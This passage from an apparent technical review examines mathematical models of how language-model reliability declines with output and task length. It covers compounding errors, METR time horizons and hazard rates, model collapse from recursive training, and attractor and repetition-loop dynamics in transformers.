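Recovery alone slows the exponential decay but doesn't remove it. The half-life rises from about 168 steps with no recovery to about 3,600 with a recovery rate of 0.5, but the chance of success still goes to zero. If contamination can never turn into permanent failure, however, the chain has only two states, and the probability of being clean settles at 0.2/0.21, or about 95%, no matter how long the text gets. Miranda proposes testing a two-state chain of this kind against LeCun's formula. If the chain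 fits the success rates of real systems better, Miranda writes, LeCun's argument is "false as a model of the system we actually run", even though its algebra is sound.

The chain shows that the error rate alone doesn't determine how reliability falls with length, so researchers also need to measure recovery. It doesn't show that language models are reliable, because all its rates are invented.

### Evidence from long outputs

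The available evidence doesn't all point the same way. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that LeCun's formula averages over two very different kinds of token. Most tokens follow from grammar and the surrounding text, and they get easier to predict as the text grows. A few key tokens carry a fact, a logical step or a reference to something far back. If there are $k$ key tokens among $n$, then

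$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k} .$$

If $e_{\text{non}}$ falls fast enough to ignore, reliability depends on how $k$ grows with $n$. If $k$ stops growing, reliability stops falling. If $k$ grows like the logarithm of $n$, reliability falls only as a power of $n$. If $k$ grows like $\sqrt{n}$, a text of 10,000 tokens has 100 key tokens, and at a 1% error rate its chance of being correct is 37%, whereas LeCun's formula gives practically zero.

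Arbuzov and colleagues cite a finding that about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend on distant context, and their framework treats that share as "small and stable". But if the share is stable, $k$ grows in proportion to $n$, and the decay is still exponential, though eleven times slower. At a 1% error rate, the half-life would be about 770 tokens. The gentler curves require $k$ to grow more slowly than the text, and for this Arbuzov and colleagues offer what they describe as "arguments from supporting evidence rather than fitted curves".

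Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, did fit curves, and theirs fall faster than LeCun's. They gave five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks that repeat one operation $N$ times, such as moving every letter of a string one place along the alphabet or adding two long numbers. The models had no tools, and an answer counted only if every position was right. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect for short strings and then fell off a cliff, at a length that ranged from 7 to 344 depending on the model and the task. Hou and colleagues could reject LeCun's exponential on all 19 of their curves. They describe the results with

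$$P(\text{correct}) = \exp(-\beta_0 N \alpha^{N-1}) ,$$

where $\alpha = 1$ gives back the ordinary exponential. To see how sharp the cliff is, take $\beta_0 = 0.0001$ and $\alpha = 1.05$. Accuracy is 95% at 50 steps, 29% at 100 and essentially nil at 150, whereas an exponential that passed through the same 95% would still be at 85%. Three other formulas with a cliff fit about as well, so the data establish that the fall is steeper than exponential but not its exact shape.

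Hou and colleagues conclude that errors at different steps affect one another. The curves don't quite show this, because independent errors whose rate rises with length would produce the same sharp drop. The curves rule out only the combination of independent errors and a constant error rate. The tasks are also unusually favorable to LeCun's pessimistic view, since a single wrong letter makes the final answer wrong, and a model that could run code would do any of them with a short program.

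*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), by Sinha, Arun and colleagues, tests more directly whether errors are independent. The experimenters gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, and at every turn the model had to look up some words and add their numbers to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, only execution. The experimenters then planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the more likely the models were to make another, and this happened in larger models too. Models trained to reason before answering didn't show the effect. This contamination is therefore apparently absent in some language models, although all of them generate text one token at a time. Anyone who claims that autoregressive generation itself causes errors to compound has to explain why it doesn't do so in the reasoning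 models.

Sinha and colleagues also use the compounding formula to calculate how long a task a model can complete at a given step accuracy. If steps are independent, a model with a step accuracy of 99% has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one with 99.9% has an even chance of completing 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would look trivial on a test of single steps, makes the model useful for tasks ten times as long.

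Agents that use tools have more chances to recover, since a failed test or an error message can expose a mistake, but they don't always take them. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents did not act on it in 88% of those cases. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fixed it.

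This result does not imply a recovery rate of zero, because the sample includes only failed runs and so excludes any run in which an agent caught its error and went on to succeed. In the three-state chain, 20 out of 21 contaminations end in recovery, but the contamination that leads to a failure is by definition one that was not repaired. Estimating how often agents recover would require annotating successful runs as well.

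### Ord's half-life and its revision

For work that takes hours, the best data come from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) gave models 170 tasks, mostly in software, and rated each by how long it takes a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length, in human time, of the tasks it completes half the time. The best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

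The philosopher Toby Ord saw a simple pattern in these results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate, which means that the chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far, is the same throughout the task. (A minute here is a minute of human working time, however fast the agent works.) This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. If $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

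$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}} ,$$

and the horizon is a half-life, as for a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

Unlike LeCun, Ord derived a testable number. Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon should be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or 32%, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, METR estimated horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Human success fell more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. People completed about half the tasks that were 1.5 hours long, so their predicted success rate at 12 hours was 6%, but the actual rate was more than 20%. Ord presented the constant hazard as a baseline and invited others to look for departures from it.

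Gus Hamilton found one. In a post dated 23 January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which adds one parameter to Ord's curve:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k} .$$

The hazard is constant when $k = 1$, rises when $k$ is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out, and falls when $k$ is below 1. Hamilton's estimate of $k$ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and 0.37 for people. Larger models had a lower hazard overall, but their $k$ was no lower.

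Ord changed his mind within two weeks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dated 4 February, he points out that a curve with an extra parameter will always fit better, so the better fit proved little. The estimates of $k$ persuaded him, because they were significantly below 1 for every model.

The revision raises the predicted success rate on long tasks but shortens the tasks a model can complete with high reliability. If a model has a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, a constant hazard gives it a 6% chance of success on a task four times that long, while $k = 0.6$ gives it 20%. But the longest task it completes 99% of the time shrinks from 4.6 minutes to 17 seconds. With the human value of $k = 0.37$, it would be a fifth of a second, which is not credible. Hamilton's curve is based mostly on tasks in the middle of the range, with little data on very easy tasks to constrain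 it.

METR's curve, a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, and each was the better fit for seven of the models. Ord notes that the data give no reason to prefer either curve, yet the 99% horizon is twenty times shorter on Hamilton's than on METR's. The estimate at the reliability most employers would want therefore depends heavily on which curve is assumed.

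Hamilton takes a $k$ below 1 to mean that agents get better as they go along. But METR recorded only whether an agent completed each task, and the curves compare tasks of different lengths, so they don't show when in a run an agent went wrong. A footnote in Ord's 2025 paper had already described how the hazard could appear to fall without any agent improving. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but its half-life is one hour on half of the tasks and four hours on the rest. Its overall 50% horizon is then 1.86 hours. A constant hazard with a 1.86-hour half-life would predict a 5% success rate on an eight-hour task, but the mixture gives 13%, because the easier kind of task accounts for a larger share of the successes as tasks get longer. To distinguish this effect from real improvement during a run, researchers would have to record when failures occur or stretch the same task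 to different lengths.

Human time is also an uneven measure of task difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the shape that Ord and Hamilton were fitting may come from using human time to measure difficulty.

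LeCun's forecast still fails, because models' time horizons have grown so much. In January 2026, METR estimated the horizon at 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. If the hazard is constant within a task, it fell about ninetyfold in under three years. Success can decline exponentially with the length of a task while the length a model can manage grows exponentially from year to year, and for most practical purposes the growth has mattered more. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours.

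The 95% confidence interval for that last figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of METR's tasks. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. Correcting one modelling mistake, which METR (2026) described the same month, cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), one of these tasks was to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' results useful.

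The horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons, reconstructed from general capability scores, with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A half-life measured on tidy, automatically graded tasks is evidence about such tasks, and an employer needs a separate bridge premise to apply it to messier work.

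### Two theorems that assume the decline

Two papers from 2026 present the decline as something they have proved. In both, it enters as an assumption.

Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, defines a model's decision advantage $\rho$ as the probability of the correct conclusion given the model's internal state, minus the probability of its negation. "Theorem A" holds that after $L$ steps

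$$\rho(L) < \rho_0\, e^{-\gamma L}, \qquad \gamma = -\ln \eta .$$

Liao assumes that each step multiplies the statistical distance between correct and incorrect lines of reasoning by at most $\eta$, a number less than 1. After $L$ steps, the distance is therefore at most $\eta^L$ times its starting value. If $\eta = 0.99$ and the advantage starts at 0.9, it drops below 0.1 after about 219 steps. Liao acknowledges that the contraction "is not derived here" and is an idealization. The theorem also excludes backtracking, resets and any outside signal that could remove the accumulated uncertainty, which cover most of the ways an agent could recover.

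The contraction may not hold for a transformer. A transformer can attend to all the text so far, as long as it fits in the context window, so that text is a natural choice for the state. If two texts differ at some point, they still differ there after more tokens are added. The distance between them therefore never shrinks, so $\eta = 1$ and the theorem no longer guarantees any decline. The contraction would hold only if the model lost or ignored what it wrote earlier. Some models may well do so on long tasks, but this needs to be measured.

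Liao's experiments don't measure whether an agent's decision advantage decays exponentially. One uses a synthetic task in which any wrong move is fatal, so the exponential decay is built in. Another puts GPT-4o and the small model Gemma 3 4B in a text-based navigation game, where agents explored more if the software periodically reset them and also pruned repeated moves. Pruning repeated moves would help an agent that walks in circles whether or not the decay is exponential.

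Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, measures how far the generated text is from a reference answer and counts the text as acceptable while the distance stays within a tolerance. The first assumption in the analysis is that extending two texts never brings them closer together. Majumdar explains that an earlier error is therefore "not undone by later tokens". A further condition is that at every step, however long the text already is, the next token has at least a probability $\epsilon$ of exceeding the tolerance by itself. From these and some technical assumptions it follows that the chance of an acceptable answer of length $L$ is at most

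$$\gamma(L)\, e^{-\epsilon L} ,$$

where $\gamma(L)$, which is never more than 1, accounts for the extra damage done by earlier errors. (It is unrelated to Liao's $\gamma$.)

The chatbot that wrote "398" and then "no, 408" violates the first assumption on any measure based on the final answer, because the correction brought its text closer to the right one. Majumdar would presumably reply that a measure based on meaning counts an error only when the model can no longer get back to the target. But $\epsilon$ is then the probability of an unrecoverable error, as in the first reading of LeCun's tree, and the theorem doesn't give its value or show that it stays above a fixed floor as the text gets longer.

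Majumdar considers a verifier that inspects the text during generation and replaces a bad passage with a good one, and proves that this reduces the damage from earlier errors. Agents already do something close to this for code, where a program can check types and run tests. A model that rereads and corrects its own work is an imperfect verifier of the same sort, and whether the bound is relevant to it depends on how imperfect it is.

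Nor does it help that LeCun, Liao and Majumdar agree, since all three rule out recovery at the start.

### Model collapse

Changing one assumption also reverses the answer in a dispute about training. Language models produce a growing share of the text on the web, and future models will learn from it. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues argued that such training can destroy a model's knowledge of the original data, beginning with the rarer features.

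The simplest version needs no language model. Draw 100 numbers from a bell curve, fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, draw 100 numbers from the new curve, throw the old numbers away, and repeat. A variance estimated in this way from $m$ numbers is on average too small by a factor of $1 - 1/m$. After $t$ generations the expected variance is therefore

$$\sigma_t^2 = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{m}\right)^t \sigma_0^2 .$$

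With $m = 100$, the average variance halves every 69 generations, and the arithmetic is the same as LeCun's. Correcting the estimate for its bias keeps the average over many repetitions constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance in a single sequence of generations still goes to zero with probability 1. When a sample misses extreme values by chance, the next curve is narrower, and without the original numbers, nothing pulls later curves back towards the original width.

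They found a similar decline in a language model with 125 million parameters when they fine-tuned each generation on text from the previous one. The decline was much milder when they kept a random tenth of the original data in every generation's training set.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) asked in their title *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* and changed the step in which the old data disappear. They studied linear regression, where each generation fits a line (or its equivalent in many dimensions) to data labelled by the previous fit plus fresh noise. If each generation's data replace the last, the expected error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after 100 generations it is 100 times what it was after one. If the new data join the old, the error after any number of generations is at most

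$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \frac{1}{16} + \cdots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times the error after one. By generation $i$, the newest batch is only $1/i$ of the pile, so its noise shifts the fit by about $1/i$ as much and adds about $1/i^2$ as much squared error. This is the same finite sum that kept a long answer correct when the error rate fell as $0.01/t^2$. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained small language models on children's stories, with loss rising when data were replaced but not when they accumulated.

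Both theorems are correct, and which one applies depends on how developers assemble their training sets. Companies have good reason to keep their older collections of human text rather than delete everything written before the latest model, so accumulation is a much better description. It is still an idealization, because developers also filter their data and no one adds equal batches each generation.

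In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues count eight definitions of "model collapse" in the literature, some of which conflict. They conclude that several of the most alarming scenarios depend on conditions that poorly match practice and are easy to avoid. The definitions matter because a bounded error can still be harmful. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues prove for a regression model that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop further data from improving the result. They call this collapse, although the error stays bounded. A developer counting on more data to keep improving models should worry about it, even if the variance of the model's output never shrinks to zero.

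## Attractors and long-run limits

Shumailov and colleagues' proof that the variance shrinks to zero is about a limit, the state a process approaches if it runs forever. Many claims about language models are also about limits, and people who make them often call the end state an attractor. The term comes from dynamical systems theory, which defines it by conditions that one can check.

A dynamical system has a state, which contains everything one needs to work out what happens next, and a map $F$, which turns each state into the next one:

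$$x_{t+1} = F(x_t) .$$

A fixed point is a state that a map leaves unchanged. The map that squares a number has two fixed points, 0 and 1, but only 0 attracts nearby states. Repeated squaring takes 0.9 to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19, 0.03 and so on towards 0, and takes 1.1 to 1.21, 1.46, 2.14 and ever larger numbers. Near a fixed point, each step multiplies a small error by approximately the map's derivative at that point. The derivative is 0 at 0 and 2 at 1, so small errors shrink rapidly near 0 and roughly double with each step near 1.

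An attractor is a set of states that trajectories never leave and that nearby trajectories approach. Textbooks usually add that no smaller part of the set has both properties, since otherwise the set of all states would qualify. The attractor's basin is all the starting states that lead to it. For example, when positive numbers are squared repeatedly, the basin of 0 is every number below 1. An attractor may be a fixed point, a cycle, or a more complicated set on which the motion never repeats. Trajectories stay in a metastable state for a very long time but eventually leave.

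Showing that a chatbot's behaviour is an attractor therefore takes more than seeing the chatbot end up in it. A researcher also has to define the state and the map that updates it, observe the system long enough to rule out a metastable state, and test whether it returns to the behaviour after a small perturbation.

### Layers, training steps and tokens

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) describes three ways to treat a language model as an iterated map. The classical definitions fit each of them imperfectly.

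| Iteration over | State | One step | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | The vectors of all the tokens | A layer adds its update to every vector | Each layer has its own weights, and a model has only about 6 to 100 layers |
| Training steps | The model's weights | Gradient descent shifts the weights | The data and the step size change along the way |
| Generated tokens | The whole text so far | The program draws a token and appends it | The text only gets longer, so no state ever recurs |

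An attractor describes what happens after arbitrarily many steps, but the small version of GPT-2 has only 12 layers, so a theorem about unlimited depth may describe behavior that the model doesn't reach. In training, the weights that are best for one batch of text are generally not best for the next, so the target changes from step to step. If every batch contains the whole data set, the target stays fixed, but at common step sizes the weights then hover at the edge of stability. In generation, the text grows with each token, so it can't be a fixed point or part of a cycle. When people say that a model is stuck in a loop, they mean that its last few dozen tokens repeat.

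Fixing the length of the text avoids the problem of its growth. Suppose the software keeps only the latest 1,024 tokens, the most GPT-2 can read, and always picks the most likely next token. The retained text then has finitely many possible states, and each state determines the next. Some state must eventually recur, and from then on the text repeats forever. This proves that every such model ends in a loop, however good its training. But GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the number of possible states has more than 4,800 digits, and the proof allows a model to write fresh prose for longer than the age of the universe before it loops. A theorem about long-run behavior therefore helps predict what users will see only if it also shows how soon that behavior begins.

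### Tokens that cluster as depth grows

The best-known limit theorem about transformers concerns layers. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat each of $n$ tokens as a point $x_i$ on a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, and treat depth as a continuous time. The tokens move according to

$$\dot{x}_i = P_{x_i}\!\left(\frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot x_j}\, x_j\right), \qquad Z_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot x_j} .$$

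The expression in the large parentheses is attention, a weighted average of all the tokens. $P_{x_i}$ removes the part of it that would push the token off the sphere. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the average favours similar tokens, and at $\beta = 0$ all tokens count equally.

To get this equation from a transformer, Geshkovski and colleagues set the query, key and value matrices to the identity at every layer. They keep one attention head and drop the feed-forward part of each layer, which transforms each token separately. Normalization puts every token exactly on the sphere, tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, and the number of layers is unlimited. They call the result a toy model.

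Under these assumptions, in three or more dimensions, the tokens all converge to a single point for every $\beta$ and almost every starting position. Geshkovski and colleagues credit this general result to other mathematicians, but they prove that the convergence is exponentially fast if $d \geq n$ and the tokens start at random. The proof of the general result uses an energy that increases as tokens become more alike. This energy rises along every trajectory until the tokens stop moving, and in three or more dimensions its only local maxima are the arrangements with all tokens in one place.

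The case of two tokens shows how fast this happens. If the angle between them is $\varphi$, the equation reduces to

$$\dot{\varphi} = -\,\frac{2\sin\varphi}{1+e^{\beta(1-\cos\varphi)}} .$$

The right-hand side is negative for every angle between 0 and 180 degrees, so the tokens always approach each other unless they start exactly opposite. If they start at a right angle and each layer counts as one unit of time, then after GPT-2's 12 layers they are less than a thousandth of a degree apart at $\beta = 0$, but still 89.9 degrees apart at $\beta = 10$. The tokens eventually merge at both values of $\beta$, but they do so within the depth of a real network only at $\beta = 0$.

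Geshkovski and two of the same colleagues proved a general version of this in a later paper with Hugo Koubbi. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, start the tokens in several tight, well-separated groups. If $\varepsilon$ measures the width of the groups and $\alpha$ is the largest inner product between tokens of different groups, then the groups stay apart for a time of at least

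$$\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\, e^{(1-\alpha)\beta} .$$

For five tokens with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0$, that is 44 units of time at $\beta = 10$ and about 970,000 at $\beta = 20$. In a simulation with five tokens on a circle and $\beta = 4$, the tokens formed two groups by time 9 and stayed in them until about time 356. A model with a few dozen layers would stop long before the final merger. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) adds that common normalization methods change the speed of contraction, so the time scale also depends on the choice of normalization, which the original equation fixes.

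Several papers relax the other assumptions, which is a form of the robustness analysis that Levins recommended. In *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024), Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet prove that tokens still cluster when they attend only to earlier ones, as in a chatbot. Geshkovski and colleagues prove that if all tokens start in the same half of the sphere and the value matrix is the identity, the tokens converge to a point for any choice of query and key matrices.

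The value matrix matters much more. An earlier paper by the same four mathematicians, *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023), had already found that its eigenvalues determine what kind of shape the tokens approach. Mireles James (2026), in *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems*, points out that the energy argument needs a symmetry between the matrices that training does nothing to enforce and that arbitrary matrices almost never have. Take three tokens on a circle with the value matrix

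$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Tokens that start close together draw closer by a factor of about 535 on every lap, but the merged cluster circles for ever and never comes to rest. Change the two diagonal entries to $-1$, and the distances grow by the same factor, so the cluster breaks up. Mireles James also simulated larger systems and found strong evidence of chaos. In one with 60 tokens, 26 of the 40 Lyapunov exponents that Mireles James computed were above 0.01. (A Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate, and a positive one is the usual sign of chaos.)

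Researchers therefore have to measure what real networks do. Geshkovski and colleagues ran one Wikipedia paragraph through ALBERT, an older language model that uses the same weights at every layer, and saw the tokens become steadily more alike up to the 24th and last layer. When they extended the run to as many as 48 layers, the clustering got stronger.

Farid found something different in GPT-2, whose layers all have different weights. For each of 20 prompts, Farid averaged the directions of the token vectors and measured the length of the average, which is 1 if all the tokens point the same way and near 0 if they are spread out evenly. With random weights, this alignment rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the 12 layers. With trained weights, it was already 0.81 before the first layer and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87. (An alignment of 0.8 means a typical angle of about 50 degrees between two tokens,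 so neither network collapsed to a point.)

The theorem correctly predicted the direction of change in the network with random weights, even though random matrices, several heads and feed-forward layers all violate its assumptions. In the trained network, alignment did not grow. Attention can't have produced the initial alignment, because no attention layer had acted yet. Both networks finish at about 0.8, so someone who had measured only the last layer might have taken the trained network as confirmation of the theorem. Farid suggests that the learned matrices and the feed-forward layers oppose the clustering, but hasn't tested this.

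ALBERT shares weights across layers and GPT-2 doesn't, but they differ in other ways too, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters. But the claim that transformers in general make their tokens converge depends on a premise linking the toy model to trained weights, and GPT-2 is evidence against that premise.

### Repetition loops

Dynamical systems theory works much better for the loops that small language models fall into. GPT-2 can keep repeating the sentence "He was a man of great wealth and power." Farid gave 40 prompts each to GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, and had them generate 320 tokens per prompt, always choosing the most likely next token. For each model, 37 of the 40 texts ended in a loop, typically 22 or 23 tokens long.

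At any temperature above zero, the program can leave a loop by drawing a different token. Suppose that the token that continues the loop has the highest logit, and that the logit of every other token $y$ is lower by a gap $\Delta_y$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the loop token's term gives

$$P(\text{stay}) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_y e^{-\Delta_y/T}} .$$

At low temperatures the sum is small and its largest term, which belongs to the closest rival, dominates. If $\Delta$ is that rival's gap, then

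$$P(\text{leave}) \approx e^{-\Delta/T} .$$

With a single rival and a gap of 5, the chance of leaving is 0.67% at $T = 1$, or about once in 150 attempts. Halving the temperature to $T = 0.5$ roughly squares this probability, to 0.0045%, or about once in 22,000 attempts.

Chemists know this formula as the Arrhenius law, in which $\Delta$ is the energy that molecules need in order to react. For language models, it follows from algebra alone, as long as the program draws from the full softmax distribution. Some software breaks this condition by excluding unlikely tokens, for example by keeping only the most likely ones that together make up 90% of the probability. If the loop token alone has more than 90%, the program always draws it and never leaves the loop. With one rival token and a gap of 5, this happens at every temperature below about 2.3.

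To test the law, Farid plotted the logarithm of the escape probability per cycle against $1/T$. The slope should equal the smallest gap in the cycle, apart from its sign. The median difference was 6.9% for 22 loops in GPT-2 and 5.7% for 21 loops in Pythia. But Farid had calculated the escape probabilities by applying the softmax formula to the models' logits, so the comparison could hardly have refuted the law. It does show how low the temperature must be before the closest rival dominates. Farid also drew samples from four loops per model. The share still in the loop differed from the calculated probability by less than 0.07, which is within sampling error and supports the calculation.

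The softmax doesn't imply that the loops are so common or that they get harder to leave, so these are real discoveries. In GPT-2, the median smallest gap was 0.36 in the second cycle of a loop, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth, presumably because each repetition in the context makes another more likely.

Whether a text can stay in a loop forever depends on how the gap grows. If the gap grew by the same amount every cycle, the escape probabilities would have a finite sum, and the text would have some chance of never leaving. If the gap levels off, the text is certain to leave eventually. A curve that levels off fit best for 21 of 36 loops in GPT-2 and 26 of 37 in Pythia, with median ceilings of 4.2 and 3.6, respectively. On this evidence, most loops are metastable at any positive temperature under full sampling.

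At zero temperature, the repeating cycles come close to being attractors. Farid compared each hidden state (the vector that the last layer produces) with the one from one cycle earlier. In GPT-2, the median distance fell from 51% of the vectors' typical length in the first cycle to 1.3% in the twelfth. It then stayed near 1% and never reached zero, because the context was still growing.

The formula also predicts how the temperature needed to leave a loop depends on the length of the text. If every cycle has $m$ exits with gap $\Delta$, a text is still in the loop after $N$ cycles with probability of about $\exp(-Nm\,e^{-\Delta/T})$. Setting this to one half and solving for $T$ gives

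$$T_{1/2} = \frac{\Delta}{\ln(mN/\ln 2)} ,$$

so for long texts the required temperature falls roughly as $1/\ln N$. With one exit and GPT-2's median ceiling of 4.2, $T_{1/2}$ is 1.34 for 16 cycles and 0.58 for 1,024.

Farid's calculation from all the logits gives a median of 0.40 for 1,024 cycles. A curve of the predicted shape fits the medians for GPT-2 to within 0.01, but only with a gap of 7.0 and about 40,000 exits per cycle. Farid treats these as effective values that stand in for many competing tokens at different gaps. The fitted gap isn't the one measured in the loops, so the fit supports the shape of the curve more than the simple model behind it.

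For a typical loop, the curve also has no data beyond about 14 cycles, the most that fit in a 320-token run. Farid extended it by repeating the numbers from the last cycle. A text with 1,024 cycles of such a loop would be 23 times as long as GPT-2's context window. The $1/\ln N$ law therefore follows from algebra and the assumption that nothing changes after the first 320 tokens. Longer runs could test that assumption.

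Farid extended the measurements to other models. Within the Pythia family, the temperature at which half the texts leave a loop within 16 cycles rose from 0.43 for the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, to 0.64 for the one with a billion. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, never entered an exact loop. On 18 school mathematics problems at $T=0.2$, it kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, and 13 of the 18 attempts ran out of tokens. The escape formula doesn't cover this failure because there is no fixed loop token to compare with the rival tokens.

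An obvious use of the theory is to design a sampler that avoids repetition, and Farid tried three on GPT-2:

- One raised the temperature whenever the text entered a loop. At a base temperature of 0.3 this cut the share of texts that ended in an exact loop from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive.
- Another deleted the loop and tried again from the point where it began. It removed every exact loop at $T = 0.5$, and 91% of the texts were still repetitive.
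- A feedback controller adjusted the temperature after every token. Between 21% and 83% of its texts were coherent, depending on the prompts and the starting temperature, while a constant temperature of 0.8 achieved 82% with no theory at all.

The samplers got texts out of exact loops, as the formula predicted. But a text can be tediously repetitive without an exact loop, and the formula doesn't cover that case. According to Farid, the context itself keeps the text repetitive, whereas all three samplers change only the randomness. Controllers that edit the context or the hidden states might do better.

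### Looser uses of "attractor"

Elsewhere, the word often describes something that a researcher saw a model drift towards. The evidence ranges from quite good to almost irrelevant.

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), Zhilin Wang and colleagues had models repeatedly paraphrase their own paraphrases of a text. The outputs settled into cycles of two, in which sentence A led to B and B led back to A. The term "attractor" fits well here because the state is the latest version of the text, which doesn't have to get longer, so the process can return to an earlier state. Many starting texts ended in such cycles, as one would expect if the basins are large. Completing the case would require changing a few words of a text already in a cycle and checking whether the process returns to the same two versions. Wang and colleagues also broke the cycles by intervening between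 rounds while keeping the meaning. An intervention changes the map, so this doesn't count against the term, but it does show that the cycle belongs to the procedure as a whole. The same model may have no such cycle under different instructions.

The most famous example is the "spiritual bliss" attractor in the system card, or test report, that Anthropic published with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. When two copies of the model talked to each other freely, their conversations tended to drift towards gratitude, cosmic unity and other spiritual themes. This tendency is worth reporting, but to show that it is an attractor, researchers would need to measure how blissful a conversation is, interrupt it with an unrelated question, and see whether the two models drift back. They would also need much longer conversations to tell an attractor from a metastable state. Even then, the result would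 apply only to the map that includes both copies. Replacing one copy with a human user, who may change the subject, gives a different map, and bliss may not be an attractor of that map.

In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) use "attractor" for a point in the network's hidden-state space. In Llama 3.1 8B, prompts about the same fictional world have similar hidden states at layer 24, even if they share hardly any words. For example, the hidden state for "Who is Gandalf the Grey?" is close to the one for a question about Mount Doom. Chytas and Singh call the average of these prompts' hidden states the concept's attractor. They propose that the layers act as a contraction, a map that brings any two points closer together. Stefan Banach proved that repeatedly applying a contraction leads to the same fixed point from every starting point.

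They found that prompts on one topic are closer together at layer 24 than at the input. To connect this with Banach's theorem, they fitted a simple repeated map to the hidden states and required it to be a contraction. Any such map has an attractor, whatever the data look like, so the fit can't be evidence that the network has one. The hidden states also don't stay near the average, because the remaining layers transform them further. In Pythia-70M, Farid found that the six layers together magnify a small change in the most sensitive direction by a factor of roughly a thousand, whereas a contraction would shrink it. Pythia-70M is a different and much smaller model, but the same measurement on Llama would test the proposal directly.

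The method works in practice, though. On a benchmark about invented authors, Chytas and Singh blocked a response if its hidden state was too close to the stored average for a banned author. In one version of the test, overlap with the forbidden answers dropped from 98% to 10%, while the model's score for general usefulness fell only from 62.7 to 61.2. The method requires different topics to occupy different regions at layer 24, but it would work equally well if the network had no attractors.

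Claims of chaos raise a similar problem. *Chaos in reason* reports that models reasoning step by step show the hallmarks of chaos. Its authors added a small random change of fixed size to the vectors that represent a prompt, let the model run from each altered version, and compared the hidden states of the newest tokens. The runs drifted apart in sudden jumps but stayed within bounds. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference $\delta$ grows as

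$$\|\delta(t)\| \approx \|\delta(0)\|\, e^{\lambda t}$$

with a positive Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$. The bounds are weak evidence, because normalization keeps the hidden states of any transformer within bounds.

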